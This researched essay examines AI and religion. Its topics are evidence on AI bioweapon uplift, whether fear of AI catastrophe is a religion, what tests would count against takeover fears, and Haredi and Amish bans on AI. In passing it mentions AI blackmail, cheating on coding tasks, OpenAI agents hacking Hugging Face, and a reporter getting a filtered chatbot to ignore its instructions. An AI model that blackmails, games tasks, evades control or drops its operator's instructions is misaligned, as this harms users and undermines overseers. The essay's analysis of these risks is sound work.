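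The best experiment so far is fairly reassuring about older models. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The tasks were harmless but required skills that a weapons maker might need. About 5% of those with AI completed the core set, compared with about 7% of those without, a difference that chance could easily explain.

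But so few people finished in either group that the trial could have missed a useful advantage from AI. Pooling the separate tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the plausible range ran from a moderate reduction in the chance of success to more than double the chance. The finding of "no significant difference" therefore does not show that AI made no difference.

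Anthropic reached a more worrying judgement about Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. In the model's system card, which reports its safety tests, the company treats it as having reached the lower of two thresholds for chemical and biological risk, which concerns weapons that already exist. The higher threshold concerns novel weapons, and in November the company judged that its newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it.

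These findings are compatible. Hong and colleagues measured what beginners did with models that are now more than a year old, and models have improved a great deal since then. Anthropic judged a current model, and a cautious company should assume a danger before it has proof, because people could die while it waits. We can't infer from its judgement how many amateurs would succeed, or how many would give up in the first week, as people in laboratories often do. But the judgement deserves more weight than the trial in deciding what safeguards today's models need.

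Aum's scientists were not novices either. The trial did not test trained people who lack one piece of practical knowledge, and they may gain much more from AI than beginners who lack nearly all of it. All this evidence is about ability and does not show that any sect today shares Aum's intentions. Groups like Aum have been very rare.

### Whether any group seeks dominance through AI

There is no public evidence that any religious group is trying to gain dominance by building or controlling AI. A group could be trying in secret, and the Japanese police badly underestimated Aum before the subway attack. But a sect could hardly hide the data centres it would need to build its own superintelligence. It could more easily misuse a model that someone else had made. The Zizians, a small group with ties to several killings, wanted to protect the world from AI and had no AI of their own to put in charge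 of it.

Someone could also try to exploit people who already believe a chatbot is divine. RAND's *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025) repeats a warning that attackers might tamper with training data to spread delusions and destabilise a rival country. This is hypothetical so far, and Spiralism suggests that even the companies cannot predict which beliefs a model will encourage.

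The company that runs a chatbot has a simpler path to influence, because it can change what the chatbot tells millions of users. OpenAI saw a small example of devotion when it withdrew GPT-4o. An employee who posts under the name "roon" wrote that many of the pleas for its return were "clearly written by 4o", and that reading them had begun to make his hair stand on end. OpenAI had not set out to found a religion, and it eventually retired the model despite the pleas.

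## Whether fear of AI catastrophe is itself a religion

Few people worship AI, but many critics think the people who fear it have founded a religion. In the strongest version of this argument, people who warn of an AI catastrophe believe that an immensely powerful being is coming, and that when it arrives it will either destroy humanity or save it, with no second chance. A small group foresaw this decades ago while the rest of the world scoffed, and they now ask others to devote their careers and money to preparing for it. Most of them are atheists, and the critics suspect that they needed something to replace God.

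Critics tend to treat three separate claims as one: that these ideas descend from Christian teaching about the end of the world, that the people who hold them behave like a sect, and that their predictions are therefore false. Each claim needs different evidence, and a critic could be right about the first two but wrong about the third.

Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, makes one of the most detailed comparisons between fear of AI and religion. Thelot says that stories of a violent passage to a better age have six stages: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a time of suffering, a threat to everyone's survival, rescue by a higher power, and paradise. In the AI version, technologists promise to free people from failing bodies and limited minds. Machines then take people's jobs, and a superintelligence with the wrong goals threatens to wipe out humanity until a brilliant researcher solves the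 problem and people live on in abundance. Thelot casts the superintelligence as the Antichrist, whereas Peter Thiel gives that role to someone who would stop it. Thelot concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties".

Thelot's six stages fit too easily. The story takes the promise of escape from the body from AI's enthusiasts and the threat of extinction mostly from its critics, so many people on either side would reject half of it. The stages also fit sound warnings. Thelot's own example of a secular rescue is scientists who work out at the last second how to divert an asteroid. Asteroids do hit the Earth, and in a 2022 test NASA changed the orbit of a small one by crashing a spacecraft into it. An astronomer who found a large one on a collision course would also announce a catastrophe that few had foreseen and demand an enormous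 effort to prevent it, and people would have to check her observations to find out whether she was right.

### Where the ideas come from

The case for religious ancestry is fairly good. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) identifies three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic movements: alienation from the present world, longing for a heavenly one, and the belief that people would live there in purified bodies. He finds all three in popular books by Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expect people to copy their minds into machines and live forever.

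Comparing cultures can help show whether a resemblance is a coincidence. Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, looks at Japan. Shinto priests there often performed rituals when factories installed their first robots, and the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature. The story of escaping the body has caught on mainly in the West. Japan differs from the United States in many other ways, but the contrast suggests that people's religious surroundings shape what they expect of machines.

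The historian Thomas Moynihan (2024), in *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, finds old parallels for both the fear and the hope. Late medieval theologians such as William of Ockham distinguished what God had chosen to do from everything an all-powerful God could do, and frightened themselves by imagining power with no moral limit. Moynihan thinks this resembles the modern distinction between a superintelligence aligned with human interests and one that is not. He also describes the Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, who believed technology was building a planetary brain and that its completion required the "evacuation, pure and simple, of the old mankind".

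Christianity is not the only ancestor, though, since Samuel Butler took his argument from Darwin. (Butler was a clergyman's son who had refused ordination, so a determined genealogist could claim him too.)

Philosophers have disagreed about what an idea's religious origins prove. In Moynihan's account, Karl Löwith claimed in 1949 that the modern belief in progress was Christian hope in disguise and therefore illegitimate. Hans Blumenberg replied in 1964 that Christianity had taught Europeans to expect history to have a direction, but the end it promised never came. He argued that people instead developed an idea of progress based on their own accumulating discoveries. They often expected too much of this idea because they still wanted the complete answer religion had promised, but in his view they had not simply taken it from theology.

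Blumenberg has the stronger argument. An idea's origin doesn't settle whether it is true, as the history of statistics shows. SSRC's *Beginning the intelligence age* (2026), an essay by the religion scholar Suzanne van Geuns, notes that statistics developed alongside eugenics, which its founder Francis Galton hoped would become "an orthodox religious tenet of the future". Drug trials rely on statistics, and nobody rejects their results because of that history. Origins do matter when a belief has nothing else to support it. Someone who discovers that they fear superintelligence only because they grew up with sermons about hell has lost their reason for the fear, and should check whether there are others.

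Van Geuns treats the phrase "secular religion" as a "guidepost" to where people have placed their hopes for a better future, not as a "gotcha". Moynihan uses the parallels in a similar way. He thinks AI could pose extreme risks, and that anyone who studies them should watch for where they are relying on inherited expectations instead of evidence. His example is the hope that a well-behaved superintelligence will permanently settle every question about how to live.

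### Whether the community behaves like a sect

Most of the evidence on this point concerns the rationalists, a community that formed around Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays on how to think clearly and his forum, LessWrong. In a 2016 survey of the forum's users, 84.2% of those who answered the question held no religious views, though only 29.9% came from nonreligious families.

Farrell's *The Singularity is Nigh!* (The Economist, 2023) compares the rationalists to medieval philosophers disputing the nature of angels. Farrell cites a 2010 LessWrong post by a user called Roko, who suggested that a future superintelligence might torture everyone who knew it was possible but did not help build it. He likens this thought experiment to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. Yudkowsky banned discussion of Roko's idea and said it had caused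 some readers psychological harm.

Yudkowsky did look like the head of a sect when he suppressed Roko's terrifying argument. But the argument gives people a reason to build the machine as fast as they can, which is the opposite of what he and most others who fear AI want.

Better evidence comes from inside the community, where Brennan's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* counts perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs, two of which ended up dealing with demons. Summarising the essay, the writer Ian Leslie says that one organisation, Leverage Research, put its employees through aggressive "debugging" of their minds. He adds that most rationalists are appalled by the Zizians, the group with ties to several killings. The critics are right to bring up these groups, which are an embarrassment to a community that set out to reason better than everyone else.

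The wider community treats dissent differently from how a sect would. In November 2025 three founders of an AI company published *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), an essay that accused Yudkowsky of practising theology. When someone reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people who worry about AI gather, it scored 108 points. *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom* reprints it on LessWrong with objections in the text. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review of Yudkowsky's book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls their plans for monitoring computer chips "draconian". The reviewer does report wide agreement among AI safety advocates that a superintelligence would be able and inclined to take over the world, but says they disagree about whether this would lead to extinction.

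The demand for total commitment also seems to go largely unmet. In *My views on Lesswrong*, samuelshadrach (2025) says that Yudkowsky has successfully started "a religion for atheists", but complains that many of the forum's users would rather keep a comfortable job in technology than campaign for a pause. Members of a sect would be expected to show more commitment than that, though this is one person's complaint and other users downvoted it.

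Fear of AI has spread far beyond the rationalists. The signatories of the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence are too varied to belong to one cult.

### Preventing the end or waiting for it

Moynihan's main reply to the charge is that extinction and apocalypse are nearly opposite ideas. In a religious apocalypse, the moral order triumphs and the world finally makes sense. Believers can prepare for that day but cannot prevent it, and most would not want to. If humanity goes extinct, however, the universe carries on with nobody left to care about right and wrong. "Extinction heralds only the ending of sense," as Moynihan puts it. People who fear extinction want to prevent it, and if they succeed, history continues.

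A religious warning can also aim to prevent what it foretells. In the Book of Jonah, the prophet announces that Nineveh will fall in forty days, the people repent, and God spares the city. And those who fear an AI catastrophe have not always sounded as if they were trying to prevent one. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls that on 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced, ostensibly as a joke, that his research institute's new strategy was "death with dignity", because humanity obviously wasn't going to solve the problem of aligning AI.

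Still, Yudkowsky went on to write a book and campaign for a treaty, which would be pointless if he thought the end was fixed. Moynihan's distinction also holds for the Last Judgment, the comparison most critics have in mind. The distinction does not show that the fear is well founded, because a person can work hard to prevent something that was never going to happen.

### The same charge against the optimists

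Anyone who dismisses fear of AI as religious has to dismiss much of the enthusiasm for it too. Geraci's main examples, Moravec and Kurzweil, expect salvation in the form of immortality and the return of the dead as simulations, and Kurzweil describes his work as a "spiritual quest". Farrell sees two rival sects, the doomers and the accelerationists, and traces both to a 1993 essay by the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge about the Singularity, the moment when AI begins to improve itself and ordinary human history ends. The accelerationist investor Marc Andreessen published a manifesto in 2023 in which Farrell counts "we believe" 113 times. Andreessen lists patron saints and claims that slowing AI down is a form of murder because people will die as a result.

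The philosopher Emile Torres, whom van Geuns quotes, also applies the phrase "secular religion" to the promise of a coming age of intelligence. In an essay in The MIT Press Reader, the humanist chaplain Greg Epstein recalls that his mentor, an atheist rabbi, used to say about God, "I never said there wouldn't be one in the future."

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Anthropic's Dario Amodei warns against thinking about AI risk "in a quasi-religious way" and adds in a footnote that prophecies of salvation and doom are unhelpful for basically the same reasons. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, objects that this is false balance in a situation that is "very clearly asymmetric". He has a point, because two groups can sound equally religious even when one is much nearer the truth. But Amodei is talking about how people should argue, and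 on that he is right, since religious language no more refutes Yudkowsky than it refutes Andreessen.

Some writers apply the charge to the whole field of AI. Singler and Watts (2024), in *The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence*, observe that human-level machine intelligence always seems to lie in the future, and suggest that AI can therefore be seen as a millenarian project, one that awaits a transformed age. The journalist Will Douglas Heaven (2025), in *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, calls the idea of a smarter-than-human machine that can do everything "a dream, unmoored from reality". Both descriptions quickly became dated. Amodei notes that AI went in about three years from struggling with primary school arithmetic to making progress on unsolved mathematical problems, and it has advanced considerably since he wrote. Believers in a second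 coming can't point to comparable progress. These advances don't show that AI will be dangerous, but they make it harder to dismiss the machine itself as a myth.

Farrell's more practical complaint is that the quarrel between the sects crowds out all other questions. At Britain's AI summit in 2023, he writes, the main event was about human survival and AI's transformative promise, while other questions were discussed at a sideshow called the AI Fringe. His criticism of that conference was fair, but Pope Leo and the clergy who signed the appeals of 2025 and 2026 have also worried about weapons, jobs and privacy.

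### What would count against the fear

Barnett and colleagues make the most serious version of the charge because their argument doesn't rely on a resemblance to religious belief. They say that Yudkowsky and Soares reason more like theologians than scientists, building long chains of abstract argument about a being that doesn't exist, illustrating them with parables and never testing them. If this is true, it is a good reason to distrust the predictions, wherever the ideas came from.

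The way to check is to take a definite claim and ask what would count against it. Amodei rejects the view that AI will inevitably seek power, but he defends a more moderate position, which can be put roughly as follows: as AI systems become more capable, there is a serious chance that today's training methods will give some of them persistent, destructive aims that their makers did not intend and cannot reliably remove. Several results would make this less likely:

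- Dangerous behaviour becomes rarer as models grow more capable, even in tests that the models do not recognise as tests.
- Researchers secretly train bad aims into some models, and other teams reliably find out which ones.
- Developers predict how a new training method will affect a model's aims, and the model behaves as they predicted in situations unlike its training.
- AI agents with real access to money and computer networks work for years without seriously evading control.

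Amodei accepts this kind of test. He writes that the search for evidence must be honest enough to "turn up evidence of a lack of danger", and that his concerns may prove moot. He also warns that a fault might stay hidden during testing, so one clean result would not rule out danger. The results so far are mixed at best. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face count against the fourth item on the list, although they did not appear to be trying to harm anyone.

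Yudkowsky and Soares make the much stronger claim that the aims of a mature AI are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", however its makers train it. They accept the test only in part. As Barnett and colleagues show, the book's online appendix cites cases of AI blackmail and cheating on coding tasks as support for the theory, but Yudkowsky and Soares say friendly behaviour is weak evidence against it, because companies train chatbots to sound friendly.

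Suppose someone gives the theory a 50% chance. They think a thorough test would reveal dangerous behaviour 90% of the time if the theory is true and 30% of the time if it is false. A bad result should then raise their confidence to 75%, and a clean result should lower it to 12.5%. If they would become more confident after a bad result, they have to become less confident after a clean one, as Yudkowsky himself taught in his essays on rationality. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that politeness in ordinary conversation is a poor test, since a model with bad aims might be just as polite. But they should then offer readers a better test and say in advance which results would change their minds.

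Their hardest claim to test is that humanity gets only one try at controlling a superintelligence. They argue that methods that control a weak AI may fail on one strong enough to defeat humanity, and that by then it will be too late to correct the mistake. The claim would be refuted if someone built a superintelligence and everyone survived, but nobody should want to test it that way. Barnett and colleagues reply that AI will pass through many intermediate stages, which will give engineers time to notice problems and fix them. This is a reasonable expectation, but it also depends on events that nobody has yet observed.

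Barnett and colleagues do not hold themselves to their own standard very strictly, either. They argue that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are distinctly human, so bad behaviour by AI supports a theory of "human drives" better than a theory of alien ones. Human beings have done nearly everything, so it is hard to imagine what an AI could do that would refute the theory. The theory isn't very comforting, since human beings also seize power. Barnett and colleagues also have a stake in the answer. Their essay opens by saying that critics think their work will destroy the world.

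A prophecy can become impossible to disprove when believers reinterpret it after it fails. Followers of the American preacher William Miller expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844, a prediction that anyone could check. When the day passed, some of them decided that the date had been right, but that Christ had begun a new stage of his work in heaven, where no one on earth could see it. People who forecast AI catastrophe could do something similar. Vinge predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years, a deadline that passed in 2023. Moving the date and explaining the error is ordinary science, but a forecaster who moves it every time without becoming less sure is protecting the prediction from disproof, as Miller's followers did.

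## Whether a religious ban on AI could gain followers and hold

Some religious communities already forbid their members to use AI. The strictest rules come from the Haredim, Orthodox Jews who interpret religious law strictly and live somewhat apart from wider society. The Amish, a Christian group known for travelling by horse and buggy, also restrict technology by religious rule, though little is known about what they have decided on AI. Both communities regulate only their own members and don't try to stop outsiders from building anything. Their experience helps to show whether believers would keep a ban, but others could still build a superintelligence if only believers kept it.

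### How Haredi authorities restrict a technology

Haredim have no single religious authority. Many are Hasidic and belong to dynasties, each led by a hereditary rabbi called a rebbe. Others follow the heads of their yeshivas, the academies where men study the Torah (Jewish scripture and the law built on it), often well into adulthood. In practice a ruling binds the followers of the rabbis who sign it, so leaders who want it to bind more people collect signatures or call a meeting.

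In 2012 about 40,000 men filled Citi Field, a New York baseball stadium, to hear rabbis denounce the internet. The anthropologist Ayala Fader told Keene, in *These rabbis are making a case against AI. Will anyone listen?*, that the original goal was a total ban, but the leaders "quickly realized that couldn't be" and settled for filters. Companies now sell "kosher" phones, certified by rabbinic committees, that either filter the internet or have no browser. In Israel certified phones have had their own ranges of numbers, so a school secretary can often tell from a parent's number whether the phone is approved.

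Schools do much of the enforcing. Many ask parents to sign a promise that the devices at home are filtered, and they can turn away a child whose parents refuse. A family that loses its school place may also lose standing with neighbours and matchmakers. Following the rule can also be dangerous. According to JNS's *Ultra-Orthodox using basic cell phones miss missiles alerts*, hundreds of thousands of ultra-Orthodox Israelis with basic phones did not receive early warnings of incoming Iranian missiles.

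The compromise also let internet use spread. By 2021 two thirds of ultra-Orthodox Israelis were online, more than double the share in 2008, according to an Israel Democracy Institute report described by Wrobel (2021) in *Internet Use Among Haredi Jews in Israel More Than Doubled Since 2008*. The Israel Internet Association's *Internet and The Ultra-Orthodox Community In Israel* (2022), a telephone survey of 795 people, put daily use at around 80%. The two surveys may not be comparable, but both found that most ultra-Orthodox Israelis used the internet.

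### Rabbinic rulings on AI

The first rulings came within months of ChatGPT's release. In spring 2023 seventeen rabbis in New York, most of them from the Skver dynasty, signed a proclamation against AI. They wrote that AI "enables abomination", meaning the heresy and filth that a user might find through it. Ynetnews' headline, *NY rabbis sign statement against AI calling it 'abomination'*, wrongly suggests that they object to the machine itself, as Erik Hoel does. A secretary for a Skver rabbi told Shtetl, a news site that covers Haredi life, that the matter affected only New Square, the village where the dynasty is based.

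It soon spread. The Bobover Rebbe called AI "the entranceway to the abyss", and both leaders of the divided Satmar dynasty told their followers to keep away from it, according to Rockland Daily's *Prominent Admorim and Rabbonim Join Call to Ban AI Technology*. In June 2023, 25 rabbis signed the broadest ruling so far. The ruling, quoted in Israel365 News' *25 major rabbis rule it’s forbidden to use AI*, covers men, women and children, applies to phones, texts and computers, and forbids AI chat even when a business needs it. The rabbis add that "there is no way of making this permissible."

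That sentence makes their ruling the nearest real equivalent to a sacred ban on AI, because it leaves no room for weighing harms against benefits. The ruling still differs from the commandment in *Dune* because it forbids people to talk to a machine but doesn't address making one.

On 4 January 2026 Rabbi Elya Ber Wachtfogel, who heads a yeshiva in South Fallsburg, New York, called an emergency meeting in Lakewood, New Jersey. Lakewood Alerts' *Gedolei Yisroel Convene in Lakewood for Emergency Gathering to Address AI Dangers* lists among the guests the four heads of Lakewood's great yeshiva, three Hasidic rebbes and representatives of several other dynasties. They agreed on a day of prayer and fasting, told schools to set firm boundaries against calling or texting AI services, and promoted phone lines that block those services. The Yeshiva World's *Second Lakewood Asifa Addresses Growing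 Concerns Over AI With Local Roshei Yeshiva* reports that they still had not set a date for the fast at a second meeting that week.

Their reasons went beyond heresy. One rabbi told Keene that people who get used to a flattering chatbot will be unable to cope with friction at home. Others appealed to *ameilut*, the toil of studying the Torah, which they consider holy in itself and which a man skips when he gets a ready-made commentary for his Sabbath table. At the second meeting Rabbi Malkiel Kotler ruled on this basis that learning Torah through AI does not warrant the blessing Jews say over study.

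A chatbot that never produced heresy would end the objection to its content, but the objection that AI spares people the toil of religious study would remain however good the machine became. The objection about toil is therefore a better basis for a permanent rule, though it gives no reason to avoid AI in other work, such as accounting.

The Gur dynasty, one of the largest in Israel, set the most precise rule in a letter signed by Gur rabbis from Jerusalem, Bnei Brak, London, the United States and elsewhere. Israel National News' *Gur Hasidim prohibit use of artificial intelligence* (2026) dates the letter to February. The rabbis forbid any "dialogue" with AI, even for work, including automated customer service, but they allow supervised tools that only produce an output, such as an image. The rule therefore depends on whether a person can converse with the machine, not on how clever it is.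 In the full report from Israel National News, the rabbis complain that people have become addicted to conversation with a "non-living entity" that serves as a convenient friend.

In May, Aaron Teitelbaum, who leads one branch of Satmar, addressed all its institutions by live broadcast. Tikvah's *In Lebanon, Did the U.S. Blink First, or Iran?* (2026) calls Satmar the largest Hasidic group. Teitelbaum said that families could once keep computers and smartphones out of the house, but "this time there is no such solution", because even a kosher phone can reach AI. He told followers to report anyone they knew with a connection to AI, as Israel National News also reported, and said that anyone who kept quiet would bear the sin.

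### How well the rulings are holding

Teitelbaum's alarm suggests that the 2023 rulings had not worked, and so does an informal survey run in 2025 by Ruth Tsuria, who studies religion and media at Seton Hall University. In the survey, 94% of ultra-Orthodox respondents in the United States used AI at least once a week, and two thirds asked it questions about Jewish law. The figures come from NEWSru.co.il's *В хасидских общинах США ведется дискуссия о допустимости использования ИИ* (2026), a Russian-language summary of a Times of Israel article. They are probably too high, since people who obey the ban are less likely to answer a survey about AI, or to admit using it. Even a much lower figure would still suggest that many people ignore the rabbis who said that nothing could make AI permissible.

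A phone without a browser can still reach a chatbot, because several services now let people talk to one by calling a number. Let's Talk Tech's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a newsletter for Haredi educators, lists the phone models that block these numbers and advises yeshivas to block them on their own lines. It says a short list of blocked numbers should deal with most of the problem, but acknowledges that anyone can set up a forwarding number and that nobody can keep track of them all. Nechemia Gottlieb, who founded the filtering organisation TAG, admits that TAG cannot yet control AI effectively and regards the difficulty as a spiritual test.

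Filters on computers have done no better. Spiriton (2026), in *The Haredim's New, Liberal Friend*, tested a chatbot on a strictly filtered computer at a public computer centre in Bnei Brak, a mostly Haredi city near Tel Aviv. The filter company had added its own instructions to the chatbot, but within minutes Spiriton got it to ignore them and advise an imaginary yeshiva student to join the army against his rabbis' orders. A man called David told Spiriton that several friends had removed their stricter filters because these made AI useless for work. He also described a meeting of his own community, one of the most hostile to technology, at which a leading rabbi said that banning the internet was no longer up for discussion.

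The bans seem to give way when they interfere with earning a living. Keene found Haredi leaders already resigned to AI in online business, which supports many of their families. The educators' newsletter treats occasional office use as ordinary and concentrates on children with phones. The newsletter and the 2023 ruling come from different people, so nobody has formally retreated from the ruling, but filtered internet became accepted in much the same way.

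Some Orthodox Jews never wanted a ban. Members of Chabad, a Hasidic movement known for its outreach to other Jews, asked the computer scientist Moshe Koppel to build a chatbot that draws on rabbinic literature. He says it is meant for learning and should not replace a rabbi. A reader of The Yeshiva World's report compared AI to the golem, the clay servant of Jewish legend, and asked the rabbis for guidelines on using it properly. *The Jewish Case Against AI* (Byron, 2026) reports that other Haredi groups mocked the Lakewood meeting, and stresses that its decisions did not bind Haredim elsewhere. A rule that rests on each rabbi's personal authority can therefore be very strict within one community without binding its neighbors.

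### The Amish

An Amish person answers to a church district, a few dozen families who live near one another and worship in members' homes. The United States has some 2,600 Amish churches, and each makes its own decisions about technology. Members usually meet twice a year before communion to review the *Ordnung*, their mostly unwritten code of conduct. The ministers recommend what to keep or change, and members say whether they agree. The church may excommunicate and shun a baptized member who breaks the rules and won't repent. Even relatives then limit contact, for instance by eating at a separate table.

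Amish districts mostly ask what a machine will do to family and community life. They often distinguish between owning a machine and using it. Many Amish people will ride in a car that an outsider drives but won't own one. They may use a non-Amish employer's computer or pay an outsider to run a website. Many will also keep a telephone in a shed rather than in the kitchen. These arrangements serve a purpose, though they can look hypocritical. A man who must walk to the shed to make a call is less likely to spend the evening on the phone.

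There is little evidence on Amish use of AI, and most of it comes from one New York Magazine article by Erik German about a family in Holmes County, Ohio. Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT* summarises the article. Lewis Wengerd, aged 21, belongs to a church that bans smartphones. When his employer asked him to research an excavating machine, he rang ChatGPT's phone number from his flip phone. Others in the settlement use AI for business emails, contracts and production figures. Daniel Wengerd, a minister, used it to write a Valentine's note to his wife, who saw at once that he hadn't written it himself. He told German that "we're not just opening the door to anything", a remark Harrison Dupré quotes in the technology magazine Futurism.

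Marcus Yoder, of a local Amish and Mennonite heritage centre, guesses that fewer than half of the Amish in Holmes County have internet access and that fewer than 10% of those have tried generative AI. That would be fewer than 2,000 people in a settlement of about 40,000. The number is probably low more because of older rules about computers than because of any decision about AI, and no district appears to have published a ruling on AI.

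If the Amish follow their usual practice, neighbouring districts will adopt different rules on AI and revise them later. This is a durable way to govern technology, partly because one district's mistake doesn't bind the next. But the restraint depends on local agreement, so it offers little support to Hoel, who wants an axiom that nobody can reconsider.

### Whether a wider following exists

Haredim and Amish together make up well under 1% of the world's population. A larger movement would need recruits from people who now use AI freely, and polls suggest that many are uneasy. Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans in June how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel. Fifty-two per cent were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned and 37% felt both equally. The concerned share rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% the following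 summer and has hardly moved since, despite three years of rapid progress in AI. Pew's question measures feelings, and many of the people who are concerned presumably use chatbots.

The best evidence for a potential following is the Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents read a description of "superhuman AI", in effect superintelligence, rated reasons for and against developing it, and then chose among several policies. Thirty per cent said that nobody should ever develop it. Another 34% would allow it only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe, according to Transformer.

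Thirty per cent of American adults is roughly 80 million people, far more than any church that has called for a ban could mobilise. But the institute campaigns for such limits, and its description told respondents that critics warned of "extreme risks", though it also mentioned enormous benefits. Respondents' opinions also look weakly held. Many backed regulating AI like pharmaceuticals, with long testing before release, but many also backed regulating it like software, which companies release with hardly any testing. The institute's summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), reports that the share saying "never" fell to 17% for "expert-level" AI, which would match skilled professionals. It also reports that 67% expected companies or governments to develop superhuman AI whatever the public wanted.

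The poll mainly compares respondents by party, sex, age, income and education. It cannot show whether religious people are more likely to say "never", or whether those who say it would still say it if the machine proved safe. Without that information, nobody knows how many of the 30% object on anything like sacred grounds.

Two other surveys did ask religious people about AI. Lifeway Research's *Protestant Churchgoer Views On Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is based on a September 2025 survey of 1,200 American Protestants who attend church at least monthly. According to Christianity Daily, 61% were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity, including 67% of those with evangelical beliefs and 55% of those without. But they split almost evenly on sermon preparation, probably the first use of AI that supporters of a religious ban would target, with 44% in favour of pastors using AI to help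 and 43% against.

The Barna Group, a Christian polling company, surveyed 1,514 American adults in November 2025 and also questioned 442 pastors. Christianity Daily reports that 30% of all adults agreed at least somewhat that spiritual advice from AI "is as trustworthy as advice from a pastor", as did 34% of practising Christians and 40% of millennials. Practising Christians generally trusted AI more than non-practising ones did, according to a second Christianity Daily article on the research.

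The same practising Christians were also worried. In Barna's *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians*, 83% feared that AI would misinterpret scripture, 73% that it would cause people to lose their faith, and 65% that it would start to replace God. Pastors were more anxious than their congregations about scripture and about AI replacing God, but less anxious about AI replacing pastors. Barna ran the survey with Gloo, which sells technology to churches and so has an interest in findings of both trust and worry. Taken at face value, the answers suggest that these Christians want better religious AI, or more careful use of it, rather than a ban.

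### Faith and the acceptance of machines

Experiments from 2023 give another reason to doubt that faith breeds hostility to AI. Mustafa Karataş and Keisha Cutright published *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making* in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. They ran eight experiments with 2,462 people in all, and registered their plans before collecting the data. They reminded some participants of God, then measured how willing people were to take recommendations from an AI or a human. The choices ranged from films and food to investment funds and dental treatment. Participants who had been reminded of God relied less on human advisers and were more open to the AI.

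Karataş and Cutright argue that this happens because thinking about God makes people feel small and reminds them that humans make mistakes, which weakens their preference for human advisers over AI. They also tested whether people accept AI because it seems as mysterious as God, and found no support for that. In separate data on 53,563 people in 21 countries, more religious people were more likely to use automated financial advisers.

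Don Moore and colleagues disputed the result in the same journal in 2024, and experiments that remind people of God have a poor record of replication. In 2015, for example, Gomes and McCullough repeated a well-known study in which such reminders had made people more generous, and they did not find the effect. The data from 21 countries don't depend on a reminder, but religious people may differ from others in ways that also affect how they invest. Even if the effect is real, letting software pick a mutual fund is very different from welcoming a superintelligence. Someone who thinks that human beings are small and fallible might equally conclude that they should not try to build a mind.

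In *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* (2023), Joshua Conrad Jackson and colleagues studied how automation affects religion, using four datasets covering more than 3 million people. Religion declined faster in countries and American metropolitan areas with more exposure to robots and AI, and among individuals with more exposure. The pattern remained when they allowed for wealth, telecommunications and other likely causes, and an experiment gave a similar result. They suggest that people turn to God partly for help with practical problems, and need this help less when machines can solve them.

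Almost all of this evidence is correlational. Places that adopt robots early differ from other places in ways that statistical controls can't fully capture, and nobody appears to have repeated the whole analysis independently. Recent American history also fits the pattern poorly. Pew's Religious Landscape Study of 2023–24, which surveyed nearly 37,000 adults, found that the long decline in the Christian share of the population had slowed or perhaps stopped. Chatbots were spreading to hundreds of millions of people at the same time.

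If both findings are right, a religious ban would be harder to establish and maintain, because believers would be slightly readier than others to accept a machine's advice, and using the machines would gradually reduce the number of believers. But the second finding also gives clergy a reason to act early. The Haredi rabbis reached a similar conclusion without such data, and Spiriton's article gives an example of what they fear. Malki, a 21-year-old who had left a closed Hasidic community, said she could not imagine going through it without the chatbot she had questioned about the outside world.

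### What a lasting ban needs

Some religious limits on technology do last. For more than a century, Orthodox Jews have refrained from switching electrical devices on and off on the Sabbath, even in cities where most people do so freely. The rule applies one day a week, neighbours notice a lit window or a running car, and rabbis have approved timers and automatic lifts that make it bearable. People who keep it also get a day of rest with family and community. A ban on AI would apply every day, and neighbours would not see a student breaking it on a phone under the blankets.

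The first difficulty is therefore detection. Text written with AI often looks like any other text, and a telephone call to a chatbot sounds like any other call. Teitelbaum's order to report offenders is one way to make up for failing filters, but it sets neighbours against one another, and a community that relied on it for long would lose trust among its members. Inspectors monitoring data centres could enforce a ban on building AI more reliably than a rabbi can enforce a ban on using chatbots, but they would need a government's backing.

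Both communities make it hard to leave. David and Shomron (2025), in *Utilizing information communication technologies (ICTs) during the process of disaffiliating*, compare leaving the ultra-Orthodox world to migration, because people who leave must learn the norms of a new culture. An Amish person who leaves after baptism may no longer be able to eat with any of their family. Consequences like these keep people in the community, but they also lead people to hide their dissent, so public obedience and private use of banned technology can rise together. Most churches in the United States could not impose such consequences even if they wanted to, because an unhappy member can join another congregation nearby.

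Secular institutions have also struggled to maintain bans on AI. Los Angeles banned ChatGPT in its schools in December 2022, and New York City blocked it on school devices and networks the next month. By May 2023 New York's chancellor wanted to "embrace" it, and by August Los Angeles was considering a looser policy. Both districts announced new moratoriums in September 2026 (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America’s Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*). Pupils could always use the chatbot at home, and no one had made a religious vow to avoid it. The new moratoriums do suggest that institutions may try a ban again after an early failure.

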